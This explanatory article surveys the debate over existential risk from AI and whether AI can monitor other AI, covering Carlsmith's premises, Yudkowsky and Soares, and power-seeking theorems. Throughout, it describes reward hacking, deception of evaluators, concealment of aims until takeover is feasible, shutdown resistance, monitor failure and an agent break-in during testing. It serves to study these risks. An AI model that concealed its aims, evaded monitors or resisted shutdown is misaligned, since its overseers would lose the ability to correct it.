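# Whether Advanced AI Poses Existential Risk, and Whether AI Can Be Used to Monitor Other AI

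## What the two questions ask

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or some other loss from which humanity would never recover. Scientists, company executives and governments disagree about how large the risk is and how much effort it deserves. One proposed way to reduce the risk is AI oversight, in which developers use some AI systems to check the work and conduct of others. There is also disagreement about whether such oversight is reliable, especially when the supervised system is more capable than its overseer or gives misleading accounts of what it has done.

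The worry that machines might escape human control is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. It became a mainstream subject on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (Center for AI Safety, 2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, though Meta's leaders had not signed.

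DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that the statement was kept short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion. Its brevity also meant that signatories committed to very little. The statement gives no probability, no account of how extinction would happen, and no indication of what would have to be given up to make the risk a priority.

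### Extinction, disempowerment and recoverable disasters

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. The main example of such a loss is permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but can never again decide how their societies run or what happens to their descendants. Power might rest with AI systems, or with a small group that no one can remove because of its AI systems.

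A disaster is existential in this sense only if the damage is permanent. One that kills hundreds of millions of people but leaves survivors able to rebuild does not qualify. The Black Death killed something like a third of Europe's people or more, and Europe recovered. Evidence for one outcome is also weak evidence for another. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down hospitals would show that AI can do grave harm, but it would be little evidence that AI could kill everyone. An argument that extinction is physically very hard to bring about does not rule out disempowerment, which requires nobody to die.

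Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, restrict or shut down AI systems that act against their wishes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues include cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Since people could still regain control in some of these cases, loss of control could lead to an existential catastrophe but is not necessarily one.

### How developers make a frontier model

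A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists releases including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Such models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Developers choose the network's layout, and the weights are set during training.

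The first stage is pretraining. For a language model, the developers feed the network an enormous amount of text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the network would have given a higher probability to the fragment that actually came next. (Formally, training lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the correct fragment.) According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the process takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. To predict well, the network has to learn grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning. The resulting base model continues text well but has no settled role as an assistant.

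In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model makes many attempts at a task, something scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences between answers, or from an automatic check such as whether a program passes its tests. Automatic checks work best in mathematics and coding. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction.

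Scores are also unreliable when an AI system engages in reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. In one experiment that Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing their evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly.

Many recent models reason in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Bengio, Clare and colleagues illustrate this with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "sugar cube" and invented reasons why the clues fitted. A reasoning model wrote several candidates, including a pencil and a candle, compared each with the clues, and settled on a coffee bean.

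An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Developers build one by surrounding a model with software that lets it run code, browse the web and keep notes. The model proposes a step, the software executes it and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. Where a chatbot might mistakenly give someone a bad answer, an agent might delete a file or send a payment to the wrong account.

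*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026) presents the latest capability tests from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Judgement lagged behind coding: AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. By OpenAI's own figures, its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March (TechRadar, *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*).

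### Why developers cannot look up a model's aims

In ordinary software, a programmer writes down what the program should do, and another programmer can read it. The code behind a frontier model describes the network's layout and the training procedure, but the model's behavior depends on its weights, a vast collection of unlabeled numbers that nobody wrote. Researchers can examine these numbers, but no method yet reliably lists a model's aims.

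Watching behaviour is of limited help, because different aims can produce identical behaviour throughout training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same score during training, so the researchers could not have told from the training record which aim the agent had learned.

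Such failures are called misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. "Aim" here means a pattern in what a system does across different situations, and does not imply consciousness or feelings. People who worry about extinction are most concerned about power-seeking, which means acquiring or keeping resources, access or freedom of action because these help with almost any aim. Misalignment can be harmless, as when an agent goes to the wrong spot in a game, but a misaligned agent that also kept its operators from switching it off could be dangerous.

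The chain of thought offers a partial way round the problem, since people and other AI systems can read it. Monitorability is the degree to which they can detect a system's misbehaviour from its actions, outputs and reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends monitoring the chain of thought but warns that this misses some misbehaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes this access to a model's reasoning as fragile, because technical and commercial pressures could remove it. Training shapes a model's written reasoning and can change how much of the real process it reveals.

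### Is the catastrophe possible, probable, or a priority?

People who argue about AI and extinction are often answering different questions. Those who say AI could cause extinction are claiming that no law of nature rules it out and that some coherent chain of events leads to it. Most versions of the argument concern superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Some rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better. Accepting that all this could happen commits a person to very little, much as few people plan their lives around an asteroid strike even though one could end humanity.

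A probability estimate needs a specified outcome, date and set of assumptions. A 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 5% chance of permanent disempowerment if someone builds superintelligence are different forecasts, and a person could consistently accept either one and reject the other. Bengio, Clare and colleagues attribute the disagreement among experts to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. They judged that existing systems could not yet cause loss of control. Their report used evidence published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the incidents of 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during testing.

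Whether the risk deserves priority depends on more than its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a research programme would lower the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.9%. With eight billion people alive, it would save eight million lives in expectation, before counting future generations. A reduction of the same size would save as many from any starting probability. Somebody who puts the risk at 1% may therefore favour a large programme because they think it would reduce the risk, while somebody who puts it at 20% may oppose the same programme because they think it would achieve nothing. Others distrust such calculations when the probabilities rest on judgement, or think that the harms AI already causes deserve priority. The 2023 statement is about priority, so its signatories could agree on it while disagreeing widely about the probability.

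### What would an AI overseer have to catch?

An overseer is a person or AI system that supervises an AI system. Researchers have used AI overseers as judges, auditors and monitors. A judge decides which answer is right after hearing AI arguments or critiques. An auditor probes a model, or reads its records, to find bad behaviour. A monitor reviews an agent's actions or reasoning while it works or soon afterwards. How well each overseer performs depends heavily on what it has to find.

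Ordinary errors are the easiest target for an overseer. A bug in a program or a false date in a summary does not adapt to avoid detection, and developers can measure performance by planting known errors and counting how many the overseer catches. They must also measure the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the overseer wrongly flags. A rate that sounds low can still produce more alarms than people can investigate. At 1%, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 alarms.

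Deception is harder to catch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues define it as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the system's own aims and actions. A deceptive system would tend to misbehave where its overseer is weakest, so a good average score on planted errors could overstate the overseer's ability to catch it. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Good behaviour in tests is then weaker evidence about behaviour in use. More encouragingly, *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the chain of thought outperformed monitors that saw only actions, and that frontier models were generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

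Supervising a system more capable than the overseer is difficult even if the system is entirely honest, because the overseer cannot check the work by redoing it. Scalable oversight is the name for methods of supervising AI on work that the supervisor could not judge well unaided. Much of the hope for these methods rests on the fact that checking work is often easier than doing it. Finding the two factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, while confirming that 89 × 97 gives 8,633 takes one multiplication. There is no such check for a research programme's plan or an argument that a new model is safe. An AI system can be excellent at checking code and still judge arguments poorly. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November results, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

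### How the answers depend on each other

According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, some of the experts who find extinction implausible expect monitoring to identify dangerous behaviour and stop it. This requires monitoring to work against deception, and probably against systems more capable than the monitor. Evidence that AI overseers are good at finding bugs would not support this expectation. If monitoring fails in these harder cases, one of the main reasons for a low estimate of the risk no longer holds. Even people who expect misaligned models to be common should lower their estimates if monitoring works there.

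The dependence also runs the other way, because an AI overseer is itself a trained model whose aims nobody can look up. If an agent attempts something harmful in one task out of 1,000, a monitor misses one harmful act in 100, and the two failures are independent, then one task in 100,000 ends in harm that nobody notices. But if the developer built both from the same model, and the flaw behind the agent's misconduct also makes the monitor miss half of such cases, the figure rises to one in 2,000. That is fifty times worse, although the monitor's score on unrelated test cases may not have changed. One response is to use overseers of a different kind from the systems they watch. Bengio, Clare and colleagues mention research on AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own, which could provide an extra layer of oversight for agents that developers do not trust.

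The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that frontier companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, even in their safety evaluations, and that the people in charge may struggle to verify whether that oversight works. An unreliable overseer can do more damage than missing a single problem, because companies use its verdicts as evidence when deciding whether their next model is safe.

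## Setting out the argument that AI could end humanity

The argument that AI could end humanity has several steps, and its critics disagree about which one fails. Most versions start from two theses in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, one about the aims an intelligent system could have and the other about the means it would use to pursue them.

### Bostrom's two theses

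According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) illustrates this with an AI system programmed to lose at chess. More intelligence would make the system better at losing, but it would not lead the system to conclude that winning was right or to start fighting poverty, even after it learned what people mean by "good".

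If the thesis is true, high intelligence doesn't guarantee that a machine will be kind. But the thesis is only about what is possible. Carlsmith, crediting the philosopher David Chalmers, points out that high intelligence might still tend to go with certain goals in practice. Developers also don't pick goals at random, and the thesis leaves open how often their training methods produce dangerous ones.

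The instrumental convergence thesis is that the same means are useful for many different final goals. An AI system trying to cure a disease and one trying to enrich a shareholder would both be more likely to succeed if they had more computing power and money and nobody could switch them off. An AI system with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore still behave harmfully, and it could have reason to seek power without hating anyone or valuing power for its own sake.

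A system can have a reason to seek power without seeking it, so researchers have used theorems and experiments to study the question. Most people could get more of what they want with a billion dollars, yet very few rob banks. A system that cares only about finishing today's task gains little from a plan that takes years. A system might also seek power and fail to get it. Someone who accepts both theses can still think that developers will avoid building such systems, that training will give them decent aims, or that people will stop the ones that misbehave.

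### Six premises and a probability

Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to supply the missing steps. He considered AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring great power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what they could achieve by gaining power over people. His argument is that by 2070:

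1. It will become possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
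5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each percentage is the probability he gave to a premise on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

The second premise uses "incentive" broadly. If people will buy tables and manufacturers can make only flammable ones, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables, even though buyers would prefer fireproof ones. Carlsmith was unsure of the premise because collections of narrow tools might do the work just as well, without any system that plans and understands power. Developers now sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks, so there is less reason for that doubt than there was in 2021.

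The third premise requires only that unsafe systems be much easier to build than safe ones and still tempting to use. A system might pretend to be safer than it is. A company might overestimate its control over a profitable product, or deploy it because a rival is about to deploy one. Carlsmith put the premise's probability at 40%, rather than higher, partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems and thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot.

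The damage threshold in the fourth premise is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Smaller failures would probably come first, and people might respond to them in time, but Carlsmith was not confident that they would. With climate change, for example, scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse when he wrote.

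The fifth premise has to bridge the very large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control. Disasters lead to recalls, new laws and sometimes treaties. Nuclear accidents, for example, helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the United States. Power-seeking systems would also face opposition from other AI systems, some of them working for people. However, the premise doesn't require a single machine to conquer the world. Chimpanzees have no control over what humans do with their forests, even though no single human rules them.

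The remaining doubt concerns the sixth premise, because a future run by AI systems might be good. Some people expect all very intelligent minds to arrive at similar, good aims, which would make human disempowerment less of a loss. Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely.

Multiplying the six figures gives the probability that all the premises are true:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

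The first two premises together give a probability of 52%. The third lowers it to 21%, the fourth to 14% and the fifth to just over 5%, and the sixth barely changes it. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the premises exactly. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Faster progress in AI could not alone explain the increase, because raising the first premise to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives only 7.9%.

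These figures are guesses, and the result is very sensitive to them. When Carlsmith used low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even someone who gives each of the six premises a 90% probability should put the chance of catastrophe at only about 53% (0.9⁶).

The breakdown is more useful for finding where people disagree than for measuring the risk. Suppose one person puts the first premise at 0.09 and the other five at 0.9, while another puts the third premise at 0.09 and the rest at 0.9. Both arrive at a risk of about 5%. The first thinks the machines are a long way off, and would change her mind if a sufficiently capable one were built. The second expects the machines to arrive but thinks making them safe will be fairly easy, so he should pay more attention to experiments on alignment.

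### Whether the number of steps biases the answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls one way this kind of calculation can go wrong the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". People are reluctant to give any uncertain claim a probability close to 100%, so adding steps tends to push the product down. A person who never goes above 0.9 will arrive at 73% at most if an argument is divided into three premises, 53% if it is divided into six, and 28% if it is divided into twelve, even though the argument is the same. If the right probability for each of the six premises were 0.99, the right answer would be 94%.

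People also struggle to imagine properly that the earlier premises are true. Anyone judging Carlsmith's fifth premise has to picture a world in which misaligned AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, even though everyone had reasons to prevent it. The defences in that world have probably turned out to be poor, so someone who keeps picturing today's world will give too low a probability. Carlsmith treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

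The opposite mistake is to use too few steps, which can hide the places where things might go right. For the fifth premise to be true, people must fail to shut the systems down, friendly AI systems must fail to contain them, and governments must fail to agree on a response. If each failure has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 51%. A person who gave the premise 80% at a glance may have overlooked these ways it could be false. Carlsmith argues that forecasting the conclusion directly does not avoid the problem, because the forecaster may not notice how many things have to go wrong.

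As a check, he redid his estimate with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to about 4.6%. This is close to his first answer, but he admitted that he had grown used to thinking in terms of the original six. A better check would be estimates from people who divide the argument differently and have never seen his numbers.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's argument

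In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They give no date and do not multiply probabilities. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) break this thesis into four claims, all of which must be true for it to hold: current techniques can reach superintelligence, the resulting system will not be aligned with human survival, it will overpower human oversight, and the first lethal failure will be final.

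The argument that AI systems could become misaligned starts with how developers train them. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) explains that they use "want" to describe how a system behaves. A chess engine "wants" to win in the sense that it defends its pieces and sets traps. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training a system to succeed also trains it to want things in this sense, though not necessarily the things its developers intended. Evolution favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, and it produced people who crave ice cream. A craving for sugar and fat was useful when food was scarce, but became a health problem once there were supermarkets. Similarly, the drives that made an AI system helpful during training could lead it to act quite differently once it has more options.

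Yudkowsky and Soares think that keeping people alive would rarely be the best way to satisfy such drives. A 2025 MIRI proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describes two ways this could lead to extinction. AI systems might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of some other project.

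The next step in the argument is that the failure would appear only when nobody could correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare superintelligence to a space probe, whose defects often show up only after launch, when no engineer can reach it. Developers can safely test a weak AI system because it could not kill everyone if the test went badly, but a superintelligence could, so good results from weaker systems may not carry over. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only when nobody could recover from a failure, and add that developers have not solved much easier ones, such as stopping models from reward hacking.

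That leaves no second attempt. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its accidents, but nobody would be left to study this one.

The thesis assumes that someone builds the machine, so the comparison leaves out Carlsmith's first two premises. His 2021 figures for the other four multiply to about 10%. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. The comparison is rough because the systems in the 2021 argument need not be superintelligent, but much of the gap comes from different expectations about mistakes. Carlsmith expects early failures to give people a fair chance of correcting the problem, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that lessons from weak systems will not be enough for strong ones.

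To rebut the arguments that AI could end humanity, a critic has to show that one of their steps is weak. It isn't enough to say that a long argument must be improbable, because these steps are closely connected. If developers can neither set nor read the aims of an AI far more intelligent than they are, the AI is more likely to be misaligned, to conceal it, and to defeat humanity.

### Replies from reviewers who accept some risk

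Kraus accepts that the danger is real, and says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, but he objects to the book's confidence. Its comparison with evolution, for example, leaves out the important fact that no engineer oversaw evolution, pausing it to run tests and make changes. AI developers can do all of this, and they have to produce something that customers find useful. This makes extreme misalignment less certain, but it doesn't show that the developers' tests would find it.

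Kraus also thinks that AI systems could help with alignment research before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares object that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a middle stage in which systems are capable enough to contribute and safe enough to use. Whether this answers their objections depends on how well scalable oversight works for research.

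A misaligned superintelligence might also fail to take over the world. In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, an AI called Sable gets past every obstacle to taking over. Kraus sees these obstacles as points where people could have stopped it, through tighter security at AI companies and laboratories or by using cheap language models as monitors. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to side with one another against people, but Kraus replies that alignment need not be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

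He replies that the claim that there is no second attempt relies on a sharp break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems too powerful to stop. If AI improves in small steps, which depends partly on how fast it can improve itself, developers could test each generation and use what they learn on the next. This is a serious reply, but small steps help only if overseers can detect a system's hidden aims before it acts on them. As Carlsmith notes, a misaligned system with long-term aims might behave well for a long time after deployment because rebelling was not yet worth the risk. It would then keep behaving well until rebellion could succeed, however gradually that point arrived.

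Changing Lanes' *Book Review* disputes an earlier step, objecting that the book never establishes that a capable AI must come to want things. The reviewer later added a note about an Anthropic experiment in which models graded transcripts. The models gave positive verdicts about 74% of the time when told that a negative verdict would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, and 3% of the time when told that a positive verdict would. The models were evidently doing more than assessing the transcripts, but a trained reluctance to cause harm would explain the result as well as any aim the developers did not intend. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for the kind of wanting the book describes.

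Other replies concern what people should do. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* argues that the details of a takeover story matter because even mildly different stories call for different research and policies. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that this requires two further claims: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must adopt it now. They also note that the book argues for these claims far less fully.

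El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, goes much further than these reviewers and rejects every step of the argument. He argues that nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, independent strategic awareness or misalignment that resists correction. His evidence ends in November 2025, so it leaves out the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's 2026 figures on automated research. Although neither is an example of the three things he lists, they make the lack of observed cases less reassuring.

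### Which premise do people reject?

Disagreements about existential risk seem to come mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They compared Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the danger is manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, but Kraus disagrees with the book he reviewed on the same two points.

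*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies two groups who reject the extinction argument for different reasons. One group expects superintelligence to give its owners overwhelming power, and so assumes they will be able to control it. The other expects AI to automate much human work without gaining the radically new abilities it would need to take over.

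*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* reworked the 2021 premises into claims that are easier to test, such as that AI systems know they are in training. The table below takes a similar approach to both arguments.

| Premise | What would count as evidence | Who disputes or doubts it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | Results on long, realistic projects across several generations of models | El Louadi; the second group in Amadori and colleagues |
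| They will have strong reasons to build it as an agent | Whether customers choose agents over narrower tools for the same work | Carlsmith left a 20% chance that it is false |
| Training will not reliably produce the intended aims | Whether trained behaviour holds up in unfamiliar situations; methods for reading aims from a model's weights | Kraus, who thinks it unproven; the first group in Amadori and colleagues, who expect owners to keep control |
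| Misaligned systems will seek power | Whether agents acquire access or resist shutdown when nobody has asked them to | Changing Lanes, on whether capable AI must want anything; El Louadi |
| They will overcome human opposition | Realistic trials of security and monitoring against capable agents | Kraus; the second group in Amadori and colleagues |
| People will not be able to correct the failure in time | Whether smaller failures come first, and whether fixes for weaker models still work on stronger ones | Kraus; LeCun, as Koçak and colleagues describe his view |
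| Permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe | Little beyond argument about values, and about what AI systems would do with the future | People who expect very intelligent minds to arrive at good aims |

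## Checking whether AI systems would seek power

Even if the instrumental convergence thesis is true, real AI systems might not try to gain power. Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that most goals reward power-seeking. Others have watched what AI models do when a rule or an operator blocks their task. Since the summer of 2026, researchers have also been able to study real incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' computer systems.

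### A proof about most possible goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether people fear power-seeking machines only because they project human motives onto software, so the proof assumes very little about the machine's goals.

In a toy case, an agent has two buttons. The red button shuts it down for good, and the green button keeps it running and lets it choose later between three final states, A, B and C. The agent attaches some value to each of the four possible outcomes, including shutdown. Suppose these values are unknown, independent draws from the same distribution. Ignoring ties, each outcome then has a 1/4 chance of being the one the agent values most. Three of the four require pressing green, so an agent that chooses perfectly will press green with probability 3/4. If the green button led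 to 99 possible final states instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

Even without a fear of death, the agent in this example usually avoids shutdown, because shutdown leads to only one state, while staying on lets it choose the best of several.

The theorem starts from any assignment of values and considers every way of shuffling those values among the states, so it doesn't need random draws. Suppose the agent values shutdown at 10 and A, B and C at 5, 3 and 1, so that it will switch itself off. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of the 24 possible shuffles, and in the other 18 the agent does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases where the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another. Whatever the starting values, at least half of the shuffles that favour one action over the other favour the action with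 more options.

They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s*, the formula is:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for being in *s*, because the agent can no longer affect it. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E means the average over all the goals the agent might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one randomly drawn reward. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

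Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, keeping the maze and the ghosts but replacing the score with an arbitrary reward. For most choices of reward, an agent maximizes its long-run average by avoiding the ghosts. This is because dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes within reach.

The proof covers agents that choose perfectly in a finite world. Turner and colleagues also suggest, but do not prove, that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else. They acknowledge that trained systems rarely choose perfectly, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward rather than an arbitrary one. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing a parameter can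 point them at different outcomes. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward, insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on. That condition does not always hold. The coin-collecting agent described earlier learned to go to a particular spot, although its training rewarded it for getting the coin.

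### Are trained systems random draws?

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such theorems support the extinction argument. He made the case in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and developed it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

Thorstad's main objection is that shuffled values are a poor guide to the values a system will actually have. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but it isn't luck that he has the values he has. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, helping her ranks highest in only six of the 24 shuffles, the same fraction as for shutdown in the toy case, but he is no more likely to hurt her than before. Thorstad argues that an AI system is in a similar position if it can learn about morality from training data that its developers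 chose reasonably well.

For this reason, the 3/4 can't be used as a forecast. The theorem supports only the weaker conclusion that developers cannot expect an arbitrary goal to be safe, so their training has to select the unusual goals that are. Thorstad expects training to do that well enough to prevent catastrophe, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to fail. The theorem can't be used to settle their disagreement because it doesn't model training.

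Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone draws the diagram. One could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can count sheep for ever but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, which would give developers an easy way to make agents retire. That conclusion may seem wrong because a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much alike. If so, counting states is also a poor way to predict how an agent would respond to shutdown. A defender of the theorem could reply that a running agent's possible futures differ in ways it is likely to care about, while Dreamland's do not. That is plausible, but it assumes something about the agent's goals, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need so few such assumptions.

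Even an agent that seeks power may not seek much of it. Thorstad points out that the extinction argument works only if agents pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Power in Turner and colleagues' sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent might seek such a position to save whales. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without wiping out all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. But countries also hold back because their rivals can retaliate, so the comparison is less reassuring for a system that nobody could resist.

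### Keeping options open is different from taking over

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that a superintelligent agent's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, an assumption Thorstad rejects, and asks what such an agent would be likely to do.

Random desires are equally likely to favour either of two options when no later choice follows. Suppose the green button in the toy case sent the agent to A, B or C by lottery instead of letting it choose later. On Gallow's assumptions, the probability that the agent prefers green would fall from 3/4 to 1/2, so the whole effect comes from its freedom to choose again.

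Gallow does find a bias towards actions that allow more choices later. In one of his examples, an agent sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, nine of the ten possible plans begin with waiting, so an agent with random desires is very likely to wait on the first day.

But this bias can lead an agent to risk its life. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. The agent is more likely to play, because roulette leads to more possible choices. The example depends on an unusual rule, since playing safe normally leaves people with more choices. An agent that is about to be switched off, for instance, can usually keep its options open by staying on. Gallow argues that this link between survival and open options depends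 on the situation, so we can't assume that killing people or seizing their resources would also keep the agent's options open. A world without people might even offer it fewer choices, because other decision-makers keep forcing new ones on it.

He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

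Gallow finds the preservation of existing desires the most plausible of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. In simple cases, an agent with random desires is more likely to keep them than to change them, because a future self with the same desires will choose what the agent wants now. This could give the agent a reason to resist being shut down for retraining. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

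Gallow concludes that people need to study what future AI systems will want, instead of trying to work it out by reasoning alone. He seems to be right. Theory gives a reason to watch for shutdown resistance, especially in agents with long-term goals, but it doesn't show that a trained system will resist shutdown, let alone try to take over.

### LeCun's objection about the wish to dominate

Yann LeCun thinks much of the fear of AI comes from confusing intelligence with the human drive to dominate. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that this drive evolved in people because their ancestors had to compete for survival and status. They see no reason to expect the same drive in AI, however intelligent it becomes, because AI did not evolve this way.

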